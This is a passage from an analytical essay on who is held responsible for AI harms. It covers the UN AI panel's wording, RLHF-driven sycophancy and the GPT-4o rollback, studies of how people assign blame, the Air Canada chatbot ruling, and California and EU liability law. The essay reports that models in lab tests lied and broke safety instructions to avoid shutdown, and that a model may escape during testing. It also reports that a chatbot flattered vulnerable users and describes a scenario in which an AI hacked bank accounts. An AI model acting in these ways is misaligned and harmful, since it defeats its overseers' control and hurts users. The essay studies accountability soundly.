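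Both organisations name the responsible people elsewhere in the same documents. The OECD separately defines "AI actors" as the organisations and individuals who play an active part in a system's life, and one of its principles makes them accountable for the system's proper functioning. The OECD kept this definition and principle when it dropped "human-defined", and in 2024 it expanded its text on traceability and risk management and moved that text under accountability. *Article 3* of the EU Act defines a "provider" as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

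The UN panel's report has no such list of responsible parties, because it isn't a law or a set of principles. Readers therefore depend more on its description of the technology to learn where AI comes from.

### "The system from nowhere"

Eryk Salvaggio, who also criticised the headlines about the Hugging Face break-in, made the main objection to the panel's wording. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel presents AI as a "system from nowhere" that operates independently of the people who build and release it. The phrase adapts Donna Haraway's critique of the "view from nowhere", the idea that someone can observe without a particular standpoint. Salvaggio thinks leaving these people out matters because countries without their own AI researchers may rely on the panel's account alone.

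Salvaggio criticizes the panel's statement that modern systems "learn from experience represented by data". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) also refer to machines learning from experience, but only for reinforcement learning. In that sense, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's attempts at mathematics problems were its experience.

The panel extends the term "experience" to pretraining data, such as texts and images, which the report calls "human cultural traces". A novel in the training data is its author's work, and calling it the model's experience makes it easier to forget that the author may object to its use. Salvaggio points out that artists, writers and publishers have objected. The panel mentions copyright mainly as something investors need clarified or lawmakers may have to adapt.

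The panel says that learning from data unifies current AI. This emphasis also excludes some systems whose human origins are especially clear, such as expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules and facts that specialists have written down. The EU definition can cover expert systems.

Salvaggio also objects to the report's mention of AI models "lying and cheating to avoid being shut down". Salvaggio argues that the models did not learn to lie, but that developers gave them prompts that did not rule out lying as a way to reach an objective. The experimenters did choose the prompts, and readers need to know about that choice. But the panel's summary describes laboratory tests in which systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The fact that people wrote the prompt does not fully explain why a model breaks an instruction.

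Salvaggio's general charge is that the report "mistakes engineered behavior for emergent behavior". Sycophancy is the best example for testing this charge because its causes are relatively well understood. It is the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they are right.

### How ratings can produce flattery

The panel reports that sycophantic chatbots have reinforced paranoid and suicidal thinking in vulnerable users, and links them to several deaths. It says that people prefer answers that agree with them, so chatbots "have developed sycophancy" "to prolong interactions and create emotional attachment". In this account, users' preferences are the cause and the chatbots have a motive. Salvaggio replies that chatbots did not develop sycophancy. Training on human feedback strengthened the tendency, and executives released the result.

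That training usually works as follows:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices.
2. They train a second network, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts people's choices.
3. They use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

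In the standard formula for the second step, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. Suppose that A agrees with the user's mistaken belief, B politely corrects it, and 60 per cent of raters choose A. The formula then gives A a score about 0.41 higher than B's. Each rater may have had an innocent reason, such as finding A warmer or not noticing the mistake.

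The third step can turn this modest preference into a strong habit. If training fully maximises the score minus the penalty,

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the odds of the agreeable answer rise about 58-fold. A model that used to give the two answers equally often would now give the agreeable one 98 per cent of the time, although four in ten raters preferred the correction. Training may stop before it reaches this point, but the direction is the same.

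DeepSeek avoided this problem in its reasoning experiment by using fixed checks. Developers have no such check for most conversations, so they rely on people's judgement and have to decide whom to ask, what to ask and how much weight to give the replies.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI made several of these decisions badly in April 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Its responses flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published a detailed explanation on 2 May.

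OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users sometimes gave agreeable answers better ratings.

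Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores an accurate answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 0.4 higher. If only the main reward counts, training favours accuracy. If the developers give each signal half the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher, even though neither signal has changed and nobody has asked for flattery.

OpenAI's routine tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests the company used to decide on releases was specifically for it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

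OpenAI therefore chose the new reward, its weight, the tests and the release date, and decided to go ahead despite the testers' doubts. It did not foresee how the changes would combine, but it could have foreseen this type of problem, which it had already discussed and could have tested for. This is the company's own early assessment, and outsiders cannot rerun the training to check it.

The case supports most of Salvaggio's explanation, since human feedback strengthened the tendency and people decided to release the model. It gives less support to the further claim that sycophancy is a by-product of a business model based on engagement. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, not how long the user stayed. OpenAI's account does not show that it added the reward to keep people using ChatGPT, though it may well have hoped that better-liked answers would have that effect.

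The contrast between engineered and emergent behaviour is also too sharp. GPT-4o's flattery resulted from engineering, but OpenAI did not intend it, so it was also emergent in the sense that it was not deliberately trained. Salvaggio partly concedes this by calling sycophancy a by-product. The panel's mistake was to leave out the people who set the rewards. It could have included them and still acknowledged that the result surprised them. For example, it could have written that companies train chatbots on ratings that often favour agreement, and that OpenAI released one such model without testing it for flattery.

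### The rest of the panel's report

Elsewhere, the panel often names people's choices. On the same page as its account of sycophancy, it writes that "AI persuasion is engineered, not inevitable" and attributes it to development and deployment choices. It cites research in which post-training made a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive and prompting added up to 27 per cent more. Even in the passage on sycophancy, the panel criticises AI systems "rewarded for validation rather than accuracy or care", although it does not mention who rewards them. It later writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems.

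The panel reports that private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable models of 2025, so many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. The panel also warns that teaching the public about AI does not replace "developer responsibility".

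Salvaggio's statement that the people responsible are "effectively absent" from the report is therefore too strong. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object to how the panel handles funding, disagreement and evidence from AI companies. But unlike Salvaggio, they credit the panel with insisting that the outcomes of AI depend on human and institutional choices.

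The panel still treats achievements and harms differently. When it describes an AI model finding software flaws that had survived for decades, it names Anthropic and its Mythos model. When it describes the death of a 14-year-old boy after long conversations with a chatbot, it attributes the conversations to "an engagement-driven AI model" and doesn't name the company. Lawsuits over such deaths may have made the panel cautious, but readers learn whom to credit for the discovery and not whom to question about the death. Birhane and Raji described this asymmetry in 2022.

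Salvaggio wants the panel's next report to start from the current report's statement that "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions". The panel wrote this about human rights, information and democracy, while discussing how platforms target, amplify and shape what people see. Salvaggio would apply it to the whole AI industry.

That would need more evidence for each type of harm. The panel also describes offenders who retrain freely available models to produce images of child sexual abuse. The developers' decision to release those models contributes to the harm, but the offenders' decisions are at least as important. The sentence would also not satisfy Salvaggio's demand by itself, because it mentions decisions but not who makes them.

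### The comparison with climate reports

Salvaggio's model for a better report is the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reminds readers year after year that human activity causes global warming. Salvaggio argues that AI is not a force of nature either, and that scientists can therefore say where it comes from and remain neutral.

The comparison with the IPCC works best as a reply to the claim that a body like the UN panel has to be vague. Tucker and colleagues point out that governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. If scientists can identify a human cause under those conditions, a panel with full control over its text can do the same.

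The climate comparison works less well as a guide to what the panel should write. The climate also changes for natural reasons, so scientists had to establish that people were causing the present warming. Everyone already knows that people make AI, so the panel would add nothing by stating it. Governments need to know which decisions lead to which harms, and who made those decisions. Research that traces emissions to their sources, which Salvaggio also mentions, is a closer parallel.

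Bengio had made a similar point at the launch briefing, two weeks before Salvaggio's article appeared. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, he told reporters that AI was not "some God-given thing" and that "it is developed by humans under societal rules and incentives". Ressa said that a handful of companies and countries were making the most consequential decisions about humanity's future. Their remarks show that the co-chairs did not regard AI as a system from nowhere, even if the definition gives that impression.

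A reporter at the briefing asked whether the panel's refusal to make recommendations would limit its influence, as had happened with the early IPCC. Bengio replied that scientists should keep facts separate from preferences, because mixing them distorts the facts, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. That is a reason for the panel not to tell governments what to do about sycophancy, but it could still report what companies did, because whether OpenAI trained a model on users' ratings and released it without a test for flattery is a question of fact.

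## Does the wording change who is held responsible?

Salvaggio and other critics assume that readers hold companies less responsible when a text describes the AI system as the one acting. Studies of readers so far show that many people blame AI systems, and that the way a writer describes a system can increase this blame. It is much less clear whether people then blame the makers less.

### Credit for a portrait

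In October 2018 Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500 and promoted it as the work of an algorithm. A Paris collective had chosen, printed and sold it, apparently using code put online by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer who received none of the money.

Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, built an experiment around a similar story. Some participants read about an AI that a human artist used as a tool, and others about an AI artist that acted by itself and had humanlike traits. They rated how responsible the AI and four human parties were for the result, then divided a $400,000 award or fine among the humans. The published statistics imply about 320 participants. Converted into standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary from person to person, describing the AI as an agent had roughly these effects:

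| Party | Responsibility | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | up 0.3 | – |
| Technologist, who created the learning algorithm | up 0.35 | up 0.5 |
| Artist, who trained it on existing pictures | down 0.4 | down 0.6 |
| Curator, who chose the picture and took it to auction | no clear change | no clear change |
| Crowd, whose work supplied the training pictures | no clear change | no clear change |

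The artist's loss of responsibility supports the accountability objection, but the technologist's gain counts against it. If the AI seems impressive or dangerous in its own right, people apparently give more credit or blame to whoever invented it. A company such as OpenAI both designs the algorithm and trains the model, so the two effects might cancel out.

The AI in the agent version of the story also did more by itself, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of this behaviour from that of the humanlike language.

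### The grammar of blame

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) compares two versions of a story that have the same events and differ mainly in grammar. A company called Health A.I. releases a program, Dr. A.I., which recommends a dangerous cold remedy. Several people end up in hospital and one dies. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I.", and the opening sentence is about the company instead of the program. 122 students then rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100.

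The company averaged 72 when the program was the agent and 69 when it was not. The program averaged 50 and 49. These differences are tiny, and the direction of the company's is the opposite of what the objection predicts.

Petersen and Almor nevertheless conclude that agent wording leads people to hold the company less responsible. They relied on a regression because the ratings were very unevenly spread, and they included the students' experience with AI in it. They report that agent wording lowered the company's rating, especially among more experienced students. But the coefficients for wording and for its interaction with experience have opposite signs, so the effect should shrink or reverse as experience grows. If they coded the wording as they seem to have for the program's rating, agent wording led inexperienced students to blame the company more, and only experienced students to blame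 it less. That would fit the averages, because most of the students had little experience.

There is better evidence that grammar affects blame when the story doesn't involve machines. Petersen and Almor describe an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky about an accident at a dinner table. People who read that Mrs Smith "toppled the candle" blamed her more and said she should pay more than people who read that "the candle toppled", and other researchers later replicated the result. "An ability emerged" is like "the candle toppled" because it describes an event without naming anyone who caused it. The candle experiment may therefore be a better guide to the effect of "emergent" than the AI experiments, none of which tested that word.

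Gebru and colleagues also worried that humanlike language makes people trust a system too readily. Bender, one of those colleagues, later helped to test this in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024). The 954 participants saw pairs of invented products, such as two shopping assistants, with a humanlike description randomly assigned to one product in each pair and a plain description to the other. Asked which they would rather trust for their own use, they picked the product with the humanlike description 51 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from half.

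Humanlike wording did make people more likely to choose recommendation systems and personal assistants. Some participants said they distrusted both products and had picked the less risky one. A choice between two short descriptions doesn't show much about how people come to rely on a chatbot over months, but the result is evidence against a large general effect of humanlike wording.

### When the law removes the machine

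People often blame an AI system even when the wording does not prompt them to. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the system an average blame score of 78 and the user 45. The story included no developer, so the study could not test whether blaming the system protects its makers.

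How people assign responsibility also depends on how large a role they think the system played. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports an experiment in which 300 participants read about a legal decision where the AI had a small, moderate or large role. When the AI's role was large rather than small, participants rated the human's responsibility at 3.9 instead of 5.6 on a seven-point scale, and the AI's at 4.8 instead of 2.0. It's reasonable to hold people less responsible for a decision they had less to do with. But if a news story exaggerates how independently a system acted, readers may excuse the people involved for the same reason.

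*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines where this blame goes when people can no longer give it to the AI. The researchers had 199 Americans act as jurors in two of four invented cases. In one of the four, an AI system deleted a business's data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Among those who passed the study's checks, 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

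One juror's answers show what can happen, alongside two other ways of reassigning the AI's share:

| Share of fault (%) | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| If the deployer took over the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| If all the other shares grew in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Suppose the victim had lost $100,000 and the court reduced the compensation by the victim's share of the fault. This juror's change of mind would cost the victim $15,000.

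Jurors moved some of the AI's share of the blame to the victim or the user in 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI. That figure includes jurors who only scaled up the other shares. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for scaling, the victim or the user still took on extra blame in 27 per cent of these answers. Telling people that a machine cannot be responsible therefore doesn't guarantee that they will blame the company that deployed it.

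Some jurors reasoned as critics fear. One assigned the AI 65 per cent of the fault because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first", and declined to blame the company because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". But the experiment did not vary the wording, and humanlike language may not be the main reason jurors blamed the AI. Those who saw more humanlike qualities in the AI systems they used gave the AI hardly any more fault (the two correlations were 0.12 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero).

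### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother died. The airline's website chatbot suggested that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking. Employees later said customers could not do this, and Moffatt claimed the $880 difference, according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

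The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, rejected this argument in February 2024. The tribunal said Air Canada's argument amounted to claiming that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". News reports often attribute that description to the airline itself. As quoted in Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held that a chatbot is "still just a part of Air Canada's website". It made no difference whether a customer got the information from a chatbot or a static page.

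The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The tribunal clearly rejected the excuse, but the case was easy. Air Canada apparently offered no evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who had designed it, so the tribunal did not have to decide what happens when nobody could have foreseen a chatbot's answer. The airline's comparison with agents and servants was also a poor defence. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, an employer who is liable for an employee's wrongful act takes on the employee's entire share of the fault. If courts treated chatbots like employees, calling one an agent would make the company's position worse.

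### Laws against the excuse

California has since banned a similar excuse. AB 316 was enacted in October 2025 after a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026. Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, people or companies that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves by arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

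The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether someone else was at fault. A company can't argue that the AI did it, but can argue that nobody could have known what the AI would do. It can also argue that the victim was careless, which some mock jurors concluded without prompting.

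The statute's definition of AI, like the OECD's revised one, doesn't specify whose objectives a system has, but the statute's next sentence applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further, because injured people do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. They have to show that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them. According to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the rules into national law. The rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December, so in early December no court had yet applied them. Several provisions affect companies whose AI systems behave unexpectedly:

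- Software counts as a product. In the directive's preamble, the European Union says that courts should treat AI providers as manufacturers.
- When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability to "continue to learn or acquire new features" after release.
- A manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that a defect arose after release if it came from software still under the manufacturer's control.
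- If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, but the injured person shows that one is likely, the court must presume it. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise.
- Contracts, including the software licences that Nissenbaum criticised, cannot exclude liability to the injured person.

Judges may also order companies to disclose evidence. That could matter in disputes about training data, since outsiders usually can't search it themselves.

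The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan Chase's warning in October that customers who gave an AI agent their login details would bear any resulting losses.

A manufacturer is also exempt if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so the rules might not cover a model that escapes during testing. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, and one wanted it to cover testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).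 A centre-right member replied that the AI Act already provided a full set of rules. Sam Altman has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

### The responsibility gap

Both the California statute and the EU directive leave room for an argument that the philosopher Andreas Matthias made in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for what a machine does because they can predict and control it. The makers of a machine that learns did not write the rules it ends up following, and they may be unable to predict how it will act in a new situation. It then seems unfair to blame either them or the user, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

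This argument is more serious than Air Canada's because it doesn't depend on the machine being responsible for its own actions. It also fits cases such as the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI did not expect.

However, people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 100,000, and people have ten million medical conversations with it. Its developers can't predict which conversations will go wrong, but they can expect about 100 to. If they knew the rate, or could have measured it, it is fair to ask why they released the chatbot and what precautions they took.

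This reply has become stronger since 2004, because some developers now argue that they must release a model to discover what it can do. A company that gives this reason for a release cannot later excuse itself by saying it had no idea the model might behave unexpectedly.

Releasing a system known to be unpredictable is not always blameworthy. A drug company that runs proper trials, warns patients and watches for problems may have done nothing wrong when a rare side effect appears. The same could be true of an AI developer. But the side effect still harms the patient, and someone has to bear the loss.

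Strict liability, which does not depend on fault, settles who pays without deciding who deserves blame. Nguyen and colleagues cite a classic argument for it by the California judge Roger Traynor, who wrote in 1944 that a manufacturer can insure against the risk of injury and spread the expense among the public as "a cost of doing business". On this view, a company that profits from an unpredictable system should pay for accidents the system causes, even if nobody could have prevented them. Matthias could accept this, since a duty to pay does not imply moral guilt.

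The EU directive does not go quite that far. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence resembles Matthias's responsibility gap but is much narrower, because it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the company knew. A developer therefore gains nothing by failing to look. For software that the manufacturer still controls, discoveries made after release count too. Member states may keep existing rules that deny manufacturers this defence, or introduce new ones for particular kinds of product.

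The defence should also become harder to use as research improves. Once a method such as forecasting with hints can reveal a dangerous ability early, a developer can hardly claim that nobody could have discovered it.

People may expect those responsible for an injury to see it as their own doing, as well as to pay compensation. *Find the Gap*, a philosophical paper on AI and responsibility, describes artists who use image generators. By the usual standards they are responsible for their pictures, because they know what they asked for and choose which picture to publish. Yet some are indifferent when critics point out that their pictures draw on other artists' work without credit, although they would be ashamed to be caught copying by hand. A company could likewise pay for every injury its model causes and still regard the injuries as the model's doing.
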